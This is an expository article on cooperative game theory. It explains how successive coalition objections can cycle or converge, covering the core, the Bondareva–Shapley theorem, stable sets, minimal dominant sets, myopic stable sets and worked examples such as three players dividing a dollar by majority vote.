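# Outvoting and domination in coalitional games, and why successive objections can cycle without reaching the core

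## Coalitional games, domination and the core

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements and divide what they earn together. Its basic model, the coalitional game, consists of a set N of n players and a number v(S) for each group S of them, called a coalition. The number v(S), the worth of S, is the total that its members can obtain without the other players. Players can transfer money freely, so a coalition can split its worth however it likes. The problem is how to divide v(N), the worth of the grand coalition N, given that a coalition which receives less than its worth has a reason to refuse.

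The core is the set of divisions that give no coalition such a reason. As Serrano (2007) recounts in *Cooperative Games*, Edgeworth described these "final settlements" for a trading economy in 1881, and Gillies brought them into game theory in 1959. The core is static in that it identifies the divisions at which bargaining could stop, but not how players could reach them from some other division. When one coalition rejects a division and replaces it with another, a second coalition may reject the replacement. A series of such rejections may end in the core, but it may also return to where it began or go on forever, even when the core is not empty.

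### A game with three players

The numbers of a small example come from Laplace Mermoud (2024), in *On the formation of steady coalitions*. Three players own the links of a network, and the worth of a coalition is the largest flow that its own links can carry from one end to the other. Writing v(12) for the worth of players 1 and 2 together, the game is:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = v(13) = 8, v(23) = 4, v(N) = 12.

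An allocation x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) divides all of v(N) among the players, and x(S) is the total that coalition S receives from it. An imputation is an allocation that gives every player at least what that player can obtain alone. In this game (−1, 7, 6) is an allocation but not an imputation, because player 1 would do better alone. The excess of S at x is v(S) − x(S), the amount by which the coalition's total falls short of its worth. At (2, 5, 5), players 1 and 2 receive 7 but could obtain 8 together, so their excess is 1, as is that of players 1 and 3. Players 2 and 3 receive 10 against a worth of 4, so their excess is −6 and they have no reason to object.

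An allocation y strictly dominates x via S if every member of S gets more in y than in x and S can obtain its part of y on its own, meaning that y(S) is at most v(S). Weak domination relaxes the first condition, requiring only that no member of S gets less and at least one gets more. To object to x is to replace it with an allocation that dominates it. For example, players 1 and 2 can object to (2, 5, 5) with (2.5, 5.5, 4), which strictly dominates it, or with (3, 5, 4), which dominates it only weakly because player 2 gains nothing.

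A coalition can object exactly when its excess is positive. If y dominates x via S, then x(S) < y(S) ≤ v(S), so the excess v(S) − x(S) is positive. Conversely, if a coalition S of s members has a positive excess e at x, each member can receive e/s more than before. The members then receive v(S) in total, which S can secure on its own, and the other players divide the remaining v(N) − v(S). Béal, Rémila and Solal (2012), in *An optimal bound to access the core in TU-games*, build their objections with this equal split. If the new allocation must also be an imputation, the remainder has to give each outsider at least what they could get alone, which is possible unless v(S) plus the outsiders' individual worths exceeds v(N).

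The core is therefore the set of allocations x with x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, or equivalently the allocations that no other allocation dominates. Strict and weak domination yield the same core because a coalition can raise either kind of objection exactly when its excess is positive. In the example, the core is a triangle with corners (4, 4, 4), (8, 4, 0) and (8, 0, 4), and the allocation (6, 3, 3) lies inside it.

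### When a core exists

With three players, a floor and a ceiling for each player settle whether the core is empty. In a core allocation player 1 gets at least v(1). Player 1 also gets at most v(N) − v(23), because players 2 and 3 must receive v(23) between them. The same holds for the other two players. Suppose that no partition (a split of the players into separate coalitions) has a total worth above v(N). Then no floor lies above its ceiling, and the three floors add up to no more than v(N). All that remains is whether the ceilings leave room to hand out the whole of v(N). They add up to 3v(N) − [v(12) + v(13) + v(23)], and this reaches v(N) exactly when

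v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(N).

In the network game the ceilings are 8, 4 and 4, and the inequality holds, since 20 ≤ 24. Laplace Mermoud also describes a three-player game in which it fails. Each pair is worth 0.8, the grand coalition is worth 1, and a single player is worth nothing. No partition is worth more than 1, but the values of the three pairs add up to 2.4, more than twice the value of the grand coalition, so the core is empty. The weights on coalitions can be read as shares of time. If each pair works together for half the day, every player works exactly one day and the three pairs produce 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, more than the 1 that the grand coalition produces.

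Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 independently found the condition for any number of players. A balanced collection is a family of coalitions with positive weights λ_S such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Every partition is a balanced collection with all weights equal to 1, and the three pairs form another with weights of one half. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is nonempty if and only if

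Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection. A game that meets these inequalities is a balanced game. One direction is quick: multiply each core inequality x(S) ≥ v(S) by its weight and add them up. Each player's payoff then counts with total weight 1, so the payoffs sum to v(N). The converse takes more machinery. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, proves it by separating two convex sets of games with a hyperplane, and *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derives the theorem from a result in finance, the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing.

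Although there are infinitely many weightings, the condition only needs to be checked for minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) explains that this leaves a finite list of linear inequalities. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, generated the full list for up to seven players. Ray gives a much shorter test for games in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size. In these games, the core is nonempty when no smaller coalition has a higher worth per head than the grand coalition. The game with pairs worth 0.8 fails this test because each pair has 0.4 per head, while the grand coalition has one third.

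### Domination as a sequence of moves

Domination compares two allocations. It becomes a process when a coalition with positive excess at the current allocation objects, its proposal becomes the new allocation, and the step is repeated. *The Equivalence of the Minimal Dominant Set and the Myopic Stable Set* (Herings and Kóczy, 2020) traces the study of such processes back to Stearns in 1968.

The definition of domination does not determine the path. At (2, 5, 5) two coalitions have the same excess, and nothing determines which of them moves. Either has a continuum of possible improvements. For example, players 1 and 2 can divide their extra unit in any proportion, or claim only part of it. In the network game a pair has only one outsider, who receives whatever is left, but with two or more outsiders the coalition's own gains do not determine how the outsiders share the remainder.

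Laplace Mermoud treats an objection as a threat to leave, which gives the outsiders a reason to accept it. If players 1 and 2 shut down their links, player 3 is left with 0, so player 3 does better to accept 4 in the allocation (2.5, 5.5, 4). The argument applies to every balanced game, because the outsiders to an objection by S keep at least v(N) − v(S), and they cannot make more than that by themselves. The outsiders therefore gain nothing by leaving together, but they may still refuse to accept the objection. Player 3, for example, could make player 1 a better offer.

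Herings and Kóczy use a different model, in which the objecting coalition leaves, the partners it abandons split into single players, and coalitions that lose no members keep their payoffs. Under that rule, player 3 would drop to 0 and the three payoffs would add up to 8 instead of 12. Kawasaki (2022) cites work by Ray and Vohra on "coalitional sovereignty", the question of what one coalition may do to another, and their warning that the answer can affect the results. Below, an objection replaces one full allocation of v(N) with another unless a different rule is stated.

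Suppose now that in the network game each objecting pair takes its whole excess and splits it equally.

| Allocation | Excess of {1, 2} | Excess of {1, 3} | Next to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 5) | 1 | 1 | {1, 2} |
| (2.5, 5.5, 4) | 0 | 1.5 | {1, 3} |
| (3.25, 4, 4.75) | 0.75 | 0 | {1, 2} |
| (3.625, 4.375, 4) | 0 | 0.375 | {1, 3} |
| (3.8125, 4, 4.1875) | 0.1875 | 0 | {1, 2} |

Domination is not transitive. The second allocation dominates the first and the third dominates the second, but the third does not dominate the first. Compared with (2, 5, 5), (3.25, 4, 4.75) is better for player 1 but worse for the other two, and player 1 can secure nothing alone. Two successive steps by the same coalition would combine into one, because its members gain both times and can still secure their final payoffs. This can fail when the coalitions differ, because the second step may reverse a member's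 gain from the first, as when player 2 rises from 5 to 5.5 and then falls to 4.

Without transitivity, a sequence of objections can return to the allocation it started from. Such a sequence is a cycle. The one in the table cannot be a cycle, because player 1 belongs to both pairs and gains at every step. Where no player sits in every objecting coalition, that safeguard is gone. (Outvoting, a stricter relation than domination, is transitive and so cannot cycle.)

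### Stable sets and stable cores

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory in 1944, used stable sets rather than the core as their solution. Under strict domination, a set of imputations is stable if no member dominates another (internal stability) and every imputation outside the set is dominated by at least one member (external stability).

Stable sets are hard to work with. A game can have many of them, and Lucas proved in 1968 that some games have none. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020), in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, quote Aumann's complaint that finding them takes "a new tour de force of mathematical reasoning for each game". The core is easier to handle. Every stable set contains it, because external stability requires every allocation outside the set to be dominated by one inside it, and nothing dominates a core allocation.

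The core is always internally stable. It is called a stable core if it is also externally stable, meaning that every imputation outside it is strictly dominated in a single step by some core allocation. A stable core is the game's only stable set. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that convex games have stable cores. A game is convex if v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) for all coalitions S and T, which roughly means that a player adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

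The network game is not convex, and its core is not stable. Every core allocation gives players 2 and 3 at most 4 each, so moving from (2, 5, 5) directly into the core would leave both worse off, and player 1 cannot object alone. Raising v(N) from 12 to 16, with the other worths unchanged, makes the game convex.

Because no core allocation dominates (2, 5, 5), Laplace Mermoud concludes that the grand coalition will not form from there. That conclusion depends on allowing only one step. With weak objections, two steps reach the core. Players 1 and 2 first move to (3, 5, 4), and players 1 and 3 then move to (4, 4, 4), with player 1 taking the whole gain each time.

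### Existence, access and arrival

Objections stop for good only at a core allocation, and by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, such an allocation exists exactly when the game is balanced. When the core is empty, there is always another objection, though the objections may stay within a closed set, a set of allocations that no objection leads out of.

The core can be reached from a given starting point if we can choose coalitions and their proposals so that a finite sequence of objections ends in the core. If the core is stable, one objection is enough from any imputation outside it. If it is not stable, whether it can be reached can depend on the kind of domination. Béal and colleagues prove that weak objections can always lead to a nonempty core, while strict ones sometimes cannot.

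Whether the core is reached depends on how coalitions choose their objections. The equal-split objections in the table are also weak objections, and weak objections can lead from (2, 5, 5) to the core in two steps. The equal-split sequence never reaches the core, because from the second objection on, each excess is half the one before, and the allocations converge to (4, 4, 4) without reaching it. A rule that leaves more to chance can reach the core. *The Stability of Edgeworth's Recontracting Process* (Green, 1974) showed that in the recontracting Edgeworth had imagined, successive counterproposals reach the core in finite time with probability one.

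## Three players dividing a dollar by majority vote

The network game has a core, so its objections have somewhere to stop. They have nowhere to stop when three players divide a dollar by majority vote. Any two players can take the whole dollar, and a player alone gets nothing:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = v(13) = v(23) = v(N) = 1.

The three pairs are worth 3 in total, more than twice the worth of the grand coalition, so the inequality for three-player games fails and the core is empty.

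Players 1 and 2 together receive 1 − x₃ and could obtain 1, so their excess is x₃, the share of the player they would leave out. The same holds for the other pairs, so a pair can object whenever the third player's share is positive. Since the shares add up to 1, at least one is positive, and some pair can always object. At equal shares all three pairs can object, while at (1, 0, 0) only the pair of players 2 and 3 can.

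In this game, an imputation y strictly dominates an imputation x exactly when two of the three players get more in y than in x, which means y would beat x in a majority vote. Those two players can always secure their part of y, because no imputation gives two players more than 1 between them. Two divisions can never dominate each other, because any two majorities share a member, who cannot gain both from a move and from its reversal. A cycle therefore needs at least three steps.

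### A cycle, and a way to steer the vote

At (0.7, 0.3, 0), player 3 has nothing. Player 3 offers player 2 0.7 of the dollar, and the two of them vote for (0, 0.7, 0.3). Player 1 now has nothing and makes player 3 the same offer, which leads to (0.3, 0, 0.7). Player 2 then makes player 1 the same offer, and the division returns to (0.7, 0.3, 0). A majority gains in every vote, but over the three votes each player gains 0.3, gains 0.4 and loses 0.7, for a net change of zero.

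Each player sits out one of these votes. A sequence in which one player joins every objection cannot cycle, but it can greatly increase that player's share. Suppose player 3 chooses the proposals, starting from equal shares.

| Vote | New division | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 0.05, 0.95) | 2 and 3 | 1 |

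Players 1 and 2 each vote in favour twice, and both end with far less than the third of a dollar they started with. After the first vote, the player left out has nothing and gains from any positive offer, so player 3 can keep making smaller offers.

The two middle votes are unnecessary, because at (0.4, 0, 0.6) player 2 would already vote for (0, 0.05, 0.95). A single vote would not be enough, because a partner who has a third of the dollar must get more than a third, which leaves player 3 with less than two thirds. McKelvey's theorem extends this kind of steering to committees that vote on policies. The steering works only if players 1 and 2 compare the two divisions being voted on without considering later votes.

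### Which divisions can follow which

Player 3's success is an example of a general result. At most two objections are needed to get from any division x to any different division y in which at least two players have positive shares.

Since x and y differ and both add up to 1, some player k gets more in y than in x. Suppose first that one of the other two players, j, has a positive share in both divisions. Player k and the remaining player, i, can then object to x by proposing a division z in which they split j's share, with a small amount δ going to k and the rest to i. If δ is smaller than both xⱼ and yₖ − xₖ, then k and i both get more in z than in x, and k gets more in y than in z. Player j also gets more in y than in z, where j has nothing, so k and j vote for y over z.

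The other possibility is that neither of the other two players has a positive share in both divisions. Because y has two positive shares, at least one of these players has a positive share in y and therefore nothing in x. That player and k both gain by moving from x to y, so they can make the move in a single vote.

Player 3's shortcut follows this recipe, with k = 3 and j = 2. From (0, 0.05, 0.95), players 1 and 2 can restore equal shares in just one vote. Players can always return to a division with two positive shares after moving to any division that dominates it.

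If every member of the objecting coalition must gain, the three corners, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are the only divisions that can never win a majority. Only player 1, for example, can gain from a move to (1, 0, 0). The corners can win under weak objections, which let some members be no better off as long as none loses and at least one gains. At (0.5, 0, 0.5), players 1 and 2 can object with (1, 0, 0), because player 1 gains and player 2 gets nothing either way.

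### Predicting a set of divisions

Even when every division can be outvoted, a theory can predict a set of divisions that the process will not leave. *On Game Theory and Coalition Formation* (Shenoy, 1977) presents such a theory for any set of outcomes with a domination relation. One outcome is accessible from another if a finite sequence of objections leads to it. An elementary dynamic solution is a set of outcomes that are all accessible from one another and from which no outside outcome is accessible. The dynamic solution is the union of all such sets.

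Every core allocation forms an elementary dynamic solution by itself, since no other outcome is accessible from it. Larger elementary solutions consist of outcomes that the process can keep revisiting. Shenoy borrowed the idea from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. A core allocation corresponds to an absorbing state, and a larger elementary solution corresponds to a recurrent class.

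Shenoy credits Kalai, Pazner and Schmeidler with independently arriving at the same idea in 1976. More recent work on games in which players rank the coalitions they might join uses the term "absorbing set". *A characterization of absorbing sets in coalition formation games* (2020) states that every such game has an absorbing set, that objections can lead to one from any unstable outcome, and that an absorbing set has either one member or at least three. According to *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025), the union of the absorbing sets is the "admissible set" that Kalai and Schmeidler introduced in 1977.

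The dynamic solution is nearly useless as a prediction for the dollar game, because it contains every division except the three that give one player the whole dollar. This follows from the argument above, and Shenoy found the same result while solving all three-player games.

The same concept can exclude more imputations in other games with an empty core. Suppose each pair is worth 8 and the grand coalition is worth 9. An objecting pair can secure only 8, which leaves at least 1 for the third player, so no objection can push anyone below 1. Under Shenoy's solution, the process ends up in the triangle with corners (7, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 7), again excluding the corners. This triangle covers four ninths of the imputations. In the dollar game, an objecting pair can take everything, so no player is guaranteed more than zero.

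The dynamic solution is unique by construction, but Shenoy notes in the later journal article *On Coalition Formation* that it can be empty if there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, the outcomes might be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, where the only objection to each leads to the next. Objections then continue forever without returning to an earlier outcome, so no elementary solution exists. With finitely many outcomes, the dynamic solution is never empty, and objections can lead into it from any outcome.

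### How often each division occurs

A set of reachable divisions does not show which are likely. Packel (1981), in *A Stochastic Solution Concept for n-Person Games*, modeled the process as a Markov chain. The weight of a move from x to y is the number of minimal coalitions that can make it, and the "stochastic solution" is the probability distribution over outcomes that the chain leads to. Under fairly mild assumptions, if a core in a strong sense exists, it has probability one. The distribution may depend on where the process starts.

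A version of the dollar game that one can solve by hand uses four quarters. The players hold whole coins, so there are 15 possible divisions. Each move has exactly one pair behind it, so let all available objections be equally likely. Apart from the corners, the divisions come in three types:

- **3–1–0** (six divisions): there are three objections, and one leads to each type.
- **2–2–0** (three divisions): there are two objections, and both lead to a 3–1–0 division.
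- **2–1–1** (three divisions): the only objection leads to a 2–2–0 division.

In the long run the process spends half its time at 3–1–0 divisions, a third at 2–2–0 and a sixth at 2–1–1. The first figure is consistent with the moves into 3–1–0 divisions, which come from a third of the moves out of 3–1–0 divisions and all the moves out of 2–2–0 divisions, giving 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/2. The process never returns to a corner. The three 2–2–0 divisions each come up one ninth of the time, more than any single division of another type.

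So some divisions can be more likely than others even though all are equally reachable. But the figures depend on assumptions that are not part of the game, including the size of the coins. If the players divide three coins and each holds one, a pair can take only one coin from the third player, so its two members cannot both gain. There is then no objection to equal shares, and the core is no longer empty.

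### What happens to the player left out

So far, an objecting pair has proposed a complete division, including the third player's share. Kóczy and Lauwers (2002), in *The Minimal Dominant Set is a Non-Empty Core-Extension*, consider it unrealistic for a coalition to dictate payoffs to outsiders. They therefore use the alternative rule mentioned for the network game, in which a coalition leaves with its own worth and its old partners are left as single players. They also allow weak objections.

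An outcome now has two parts, a list of payoffs and a partition of the players into coalitions. In the dollar game, a pair that objects takes the whole dollar, and the third player gets nothing. All four votes in the table fit this rule. A return to equal shares does not, because the two players who object have no reason to give the excluded player a third of the dollar.

Kóczy and Lauwers call a set of outcomes dominant if no objection leads out of it and a sequence of objections leads into it from each outcome outside it. A dominant set is minimal if it contains no smaller dominant set. They prove that every game has exactly one minimal dominant set, that this set is never empty, and that it equals the coalition structure core whenever that core is nonempty. The coalition structure core is the version of the core that allows players to split into several coalitions.

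To see that the minimal dominant set is unique, suppose a game had two, A and B. Objections can lead from any outcome into A, and from there into B. No objection leads out of A, so this path arrives in the overlap of A and B. No objection leads out of the overlap either, since it would have to leave A or B. The overlap is therefore a dominant set, and because A and B contain no smaller dominant set, both must equal it.

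To prove existence, Kóczy and Lauwers sort the infinitely many outcomes into finitely many classes, each containing outcomes that have the same partition and offer coalitions similar opportunities to object. A long enough sequence of objections visits the same class twice with the same players still due to lose their partners. One can then cut the steps between the two visits and adjust the payoffs in the later steps. So for each game, some fixed number of steps is enough to get from any outcome to any other that objections can reach from it. Yang later showed that the number of steps needed to enter the minimal dominant set grows at most with the square of the number of players.

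In the game where each pair is worth 8 and the grand coalition is worth 9, the change of rule excludes the equal allocation (3, 3, 3), which belongs to Shenoy's dynamic solution but not to the minimal dominant set. Once a pair has formed and shared 8, one of its members has at least 4 and will accept no less if all three players reunite, so they cannot return to equal shares. The minimal dominant set does contain the outcome in which players 1 and 2 form a pair with 4 each and player 3 has nothing, even though the three could share another unit by cooperating. Objections can lead away from such inefficient outcomes and then back to them.

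### A flaw in the minimal dominant set

The original definition contained a mistake that Herings and Kóczy found in 2020. Kóczy and Lauwers had treated two outcomes with the same payoffs as accessible from each other even if the partitions differed, reasoning that players could regroup freely when nobody's payoff changed. In most of their proofs, however, they counted one outcome as accessible from another only if a sequence of objections led to it.

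A two-player game is enough to show the inconsistency. Suppose each player is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 2. If they cooperate and get 1 each, neither can object. If they stay apart, they also get 1 each, and because the payoffs are the same, the definition makes this second outcome accessible from the first. But no sequence of objections, however long, leads from the first outcome to the second, which contradicts the theorem about a fixed number of steps.

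The repair is to drop the rule about equal payoffs and let only objections change an outcome. The original proofs then hold, because the classes of similar outcomes never depended on that rule. Herings and Kóczy keep the name "minimal dominant set" for the repaired version.

In the dollar game, the repair affects only the partitions, by removing outcomes in which all three players form the grand coalition but one of them gets nothing. With five players, the repair can also affect the payoffs. Let any two of players 1, 2 and 3 be worth 1 together, let players 4 and 5 also be worth 1 together, and let the grand coalition be worth 2. Suppose that players 2 and 3 have formed one pair and players 4 and 5 another, with payoffs (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2, 1/2).

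Under the repaired definition, players 4 and 5 keep sharing their dollar whatever the others do. Under the old one, the same payoffs could count as an agreement among all five. Players 1 and 2 could then break away with 1/3 and 2/3, leaving the other three with nothing. The grand coalition could next re-form with payoffs (1/2, 1, 1/3, 1/12, 1/12). All five would gain from that last step, but players 4 and 5 would end up with a sixth of a dollar between them instead of a whole one, only because the original payoffs were labelled as an agreement among all five.

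### The myopic stable set

*The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments* (Demuynck, Herings and colleagues, 2018) gives a definition that also covers networks, marriage markets and ordinary strategic games. The model has a set of states, the players' preferences over them, and a rule for which coalitions can move from one state to another. Objections are strict, and the players are myopic, meaning they do not consider what others may do next.

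A myopic stable set M contains all its limit points and satisfies three conditions:

1. No objection leads from a state in M to a state outside M.
2. From every state outside M, finite sequences of objections can come arbitrarily close to some state in M.
3. No smaller set that contains its limit points satisfies the first two conditions.

The second condition requires only that the process can get as close to the set as one likes, without necessarily reaching it. Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, explain why with a single player who prefers smaller numbers and can move only from 1 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. The number 0 is also a state, and the myopic stable set consists of 0 alone, which the player can approach but never reach. If the definition required arrival in finitely many steps, a candidate set would have to contain some 1/k and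 all the later fractions. Removing its largest member would always leave a smaller set that also qualifies, so no minimal set would exist.

With the condition as it stands, every such environment has at least one myopic stable set if its states form a compact space. Uniqueness requires some continuity, meaning that if a coalition can object at one state, there must be objections at nearby states that lead to nearly the same place. The earlier version also includes an example in which this continuity fails. The process alternates between 0 and 1, coming ever closer to each, and a move to 1/2 is possible from exactly 0 and exactly 1 but not from states near them. Both {0, 1/2} and {1/2, 1} are then myopic stable sets. Coalitional games under the rule that strands abandoned partners have just one myopic stable set, which equals the coalition structure core if that core is nonempty.

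This definition uses strict objections where the minimal dominant set uses weak ones, and it requires a sequence of objections only to get arbitrarily close to an outcome, not to reach it. Herings and Kóczy prove that the two sets nevertheless always coincide for coalitional games. The proof relies on turning a sequence of weak objections into strict ones. At each objection, the members who gain give a little to those who would only break even, in amounts small enough not to upset the later objections. The new sequence can be made to end arbitrarily close to where the old one did.

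If objections occur at random, each available objection has a positive probability, and the number of states is finite, the myopic stable set contains exactly the states to which the process is certain to return. With four quarters, these are the twelve divisions other than the corners. The likelihood of each objection affects the probabilities of these divisions but not which divisions are in the set.

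### How much these sets exclude

In the dollar game, the minimal dominant set and the myopic stable set both consist of all outcomes in which two players share the whole dollar and the third gets nothing. If the imputations are drawn as a triangle, these outcomes are its three sides. This rules out the whole interior, including the equal division, but leaves open which two players win and how they divide the dollar, so each player can still get any amount from 0 to 1.

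Most of this exclusion comes from the rule about abandoned partners. If an objecting pair may instead propose a complete division, as in the earlier sections, the myopic stable set excludes nothing. It must contain every division that objections can reach from its members, which is every division except the corners. It must also contain the corners, because they are limit points of those divisions.

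Demuynck and colleagues find the same pattern in a class of voting games in which each coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and two coalitions with no members in common cannot both win. If no player belongs to every winning coalition, the core is empty. The myopic stable set then contains every outcome in which a winning coalition smaller than the whole group forms and the remaining players stay on their own, however the coalition divides the prize.

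The stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern can be much smaller than a myopic stable set. If every outcome divides the whole dollar, one stable set contains just (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). None of the three dominates another, since a move between them benefits only one player. In any other division, at least two players have less than half, and both would vote for the even split between them. Successive objections can still lead out of this set. For example, players 1 and 3 can object to (1/2, 1/2, 0) with (0.6, 0, 0.4). A myopic stable set has to be so large because it does not allow such exits, whereas a stable set does.

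*“Greedy” Demand Adjustment in Cooperative Games* (Montero and Possajennikov, 2022) gives a different model of bargaining, in which players state demands that need not add up to the dollar. Each period, a randomly chosen player finds the coalition that would leave them the most after paying the other members' demands, and then demands that amount. The process can settle at demands such as (0.3, 0.7, 0.7), where players 2 and 3 each prefer player 1 as a partner because player 1 demands less.

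Montero and Possajennikov then let players occasionally try a different demand, usually a higher one. If player 1 asks for 0.4, the increase can last, because players 2 and 3 cannot win together while each demands 0.7 and may have to come down to 0.6. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a player who asks for more gains nothing, since the other two can still form a pair. As these trials become rare, the process spends almost all its time at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Only two players can collect in any period, so the predicted outcome is an even split between two of them.

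The voting process keeps cycling because the player left out immediately offers one of the others more than half. Here that player keeps asking for half, since either of the others would still be a willing partner at those demands.

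## Four players who cycle although a stable core exists

When three players divide a dollar by majority vote, objections never settle because the core is empty. But objections can also cycle in a game that has a core, even when a single objection could reach that core from anywhere. One can construct an example by adding a fourth player and a second dollar:

- v(N) = 2
- v(S) = 1 for every other coalition S that contains at least two of players 1, 2 and 3
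- v(S) = 0 for all remaining coalitions

Any two of the first three players can still secure a dollar. Player 4 adds a dollar to the grand coalition and nothing to any other coalition.

An imputation of this game is in the core exactly when each pair among players 1, 2 and 3 receives at least 1 in total. Equal shares, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), just meet this condition. Adding the conditions for the three pairs shows that players 1, 2 and 3 must together receive at least 1.5, so player 4 gets at most 0.5 in any core allocation.

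The game is not convex, since v(12) + v(13) = 2 while v(123) + v(1) = 1, so Shapley's theorem that convex games have stable cores does not apply. A direct argument shows that this core is stable. At any imputation outside the core, two of the first three players have less than 1 between them. If they are players 2 and 3, they can raise their total to 1 by adding the same amount to each of their shares, which leaves player 2 with some amount a and player 3 with 1 − a. They can then propose (1, a, 1 − a, 0), which is in the core because they have exactly 1 together and player 1 has 1. The same argument works for the other two pairs.

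### How the cycle avoids the core

The cycle from the dollar game still works if player 4 holds the second dollar throughout.

| Current allocation | Objecting pair | Next allocation in the cycle | A core allocation that pays the pair the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) | {2, 3} | (0, 0.7, 0.3, 1) | (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| (0, 0.7, 0.3, 1) | {1, 3} | (0.3, 0, 0.7, 1) | (0.3, 1, 0.7, 0) |
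| (0.3, 0, 0.7, 1) | {1, 2} | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) | (0.7, 0.3, 1, 0) |

Every step is a strict objection, since both members of the pair gain and can secure their dollar without the others. At the first step, players 2 and 3 could have moved to equal shares instead, and both would still have gained. They could even have kept their payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 and ended the process by giving the other dollar to player 1.

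They have no reason to do so, because domination compares only the payoffs of the objecting players. Players 2 and 3 get the same whether the other dollar goes to player 1 or player 4. If player 1 gets at least 0.7 of it, the new allocation is in the core. If player 4 gets all of it, player 1 has nothing and will join the next objection.

Over a full round of the cycle, players 1, 2 and 3 average a third of a dollar each, less than the half dollar each would get under equal shares. Player 4 gets a whole dollar at every step, twice the most player 4 could get in any core allocation.

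### Why three players are not enough

With three players, a cycle of strict objections among imputations is possible only if the core is empty. Every objection must come from a pair. No player can object alone, because an imputation already gives each player at least what they could get alone, and the three players cannot all object together, because they cannot all gain when the total stays at v(N).

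Now suppose there is a cycle. Every player must be left out of some objection, since a player who took part in all of them would gain at every step and could never return to the starting payoff. When players j and k object without player i, they take at most v(jk), so player i receives at least

mᵢ = v(N) − v(jk).

From then on, player i never falls below mᵢ. Any later objection either includes player i, who gains, or leaves player i out again with at least mᵢ. Because the cycle repeats, this holds for every player at every allocation in it. Adding up the three inequalities gives

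v(N) ≥ 3v(N) − [v(12) + v(13) + v(23)],

so the three pairs are worth at least 2v(N) in total. If they are worth more than that, the game is not balanced and the core is empty. If they are worth exactly 2v(N), every player must get exactly mᵢ at every allocation in the cycle. The payoffs then never change, which is impossible if each step makes two players better off.

The proof fails with four players because an objection can leave out two of them. When players 2 and 3 object in the example, players 1 and 4 still receive at least 1 between them, but player 1 may get none of it.

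The result also depends on objections being strict. In the network game from the first section, where v(12) = v(13) = 8, v(23) = 4 and v(N) = 12, weak objections can alternate between (2, 4, 6) and (2, 6, 4). Players 1 and 2 make the first move, which raises player 2's payoff from 4 to 6, and players 1 and 3 reverse it. Player 1 gets 2 throughout, so neither objection is strict.

The requirement that the players always divide all of v(N) also matters. *The Coalition Structure Core is Accessible* (Kóczy and Lauwers, 2002) gives a three-player game in which each pair is worth 2 and the grand coalition is worth 6. Under its rule, which leaves abandoned partners on their own, the payoffs can go from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1) and back, although the core is not empty. These objections are weak, but strict ones can also cycle if each pair divides its 2 units unequally. The player left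 out gets 0, whereas the proof for imputations would guarantee 4 units to that player.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Adding a coin toss can break the cycle in the four-player game. Suppose the same pairs object with the same demands, but toss a fair coin to decide whether the second dollar goes to player 4 or to whichever of players 1, 2 and 3 is left out. Each objection then has an even chance of ending in the core, so the probability that the process is still outside the core after ten objections is 1/1024.

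The same reasoning applies to any finite set of allocations, such as those in which everyone holds a whole number of cents. If every available objection has a positive probability that depends only on the current allocation, and some sequence of objections leads from each allocation to the core, then the process reaches the core with probability one.

To prove this, choose one such sequence for each allocation. Let L be the length of the longest, and let p be the smallest probability that the process follows the chosen sequence. Because there are finitely many allocations, p is positive. Wherever the process starts, it reaches the core within L steps with probability at least p. The probability that it is still outside after kL steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. On average, it takes at most L/p steps to reach the core.

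The condition about sequences can fail even when the original game has a stable core. Suppose the four players can hold only multiples of 0.1. At (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6), players 1 and 2 together have 0.9 and could have 1, but they cannot divide the extra 0.1 so that both gain. The same is true of players 2 and 3, and no other coalition has a positive excess. Strict objections therefore stop at this allocation, which is outside the core.

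Weak objections solve this problem because one member of the pair can take the extra tenth. A single weak objection can then reach the core from any allocation outside it. From (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1), weak objections lead to 509 different allocations, 36 of them in the core. If all 509 were equally likely, the next objection would end the process about 7% of the time.

If payoffs can take any value, weak objections can always lead to a nonempty core. Kóczy and Lauwers prove the corresponding result under their own rule for abandoned partners. They choose a suitable core outcome as the target and call players "overpaid" if they currently get more than the target gives them. If an objecting coalition has overpaid members, they take the whole gain; otherwise, nobody's payoff rises above the target.

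Giving more to players who already have too much keeps the set of overpaid players from growing. When an objecting coalition leaves out an overpaid player, that player falls to what they can get alone and is no longer overpaid. Once the set stops shrinking, the sequence reaches payoffs to which no coalition can object.

### Edgeworth's recontracting

Random objections are a modern version of the process by which Edgeworth expected traders to reach a final settlement. Traders make a provisional contract, and any group that can do better makes a new one. *The Emergence of Cooperative Outcomes* (Milionis and Kaihatsu, 2011) recounts that Edgeworth's descriptions of the process were unclear and sometimes conflicting, and that its convergence to the core remained a conjecture for almost a century.

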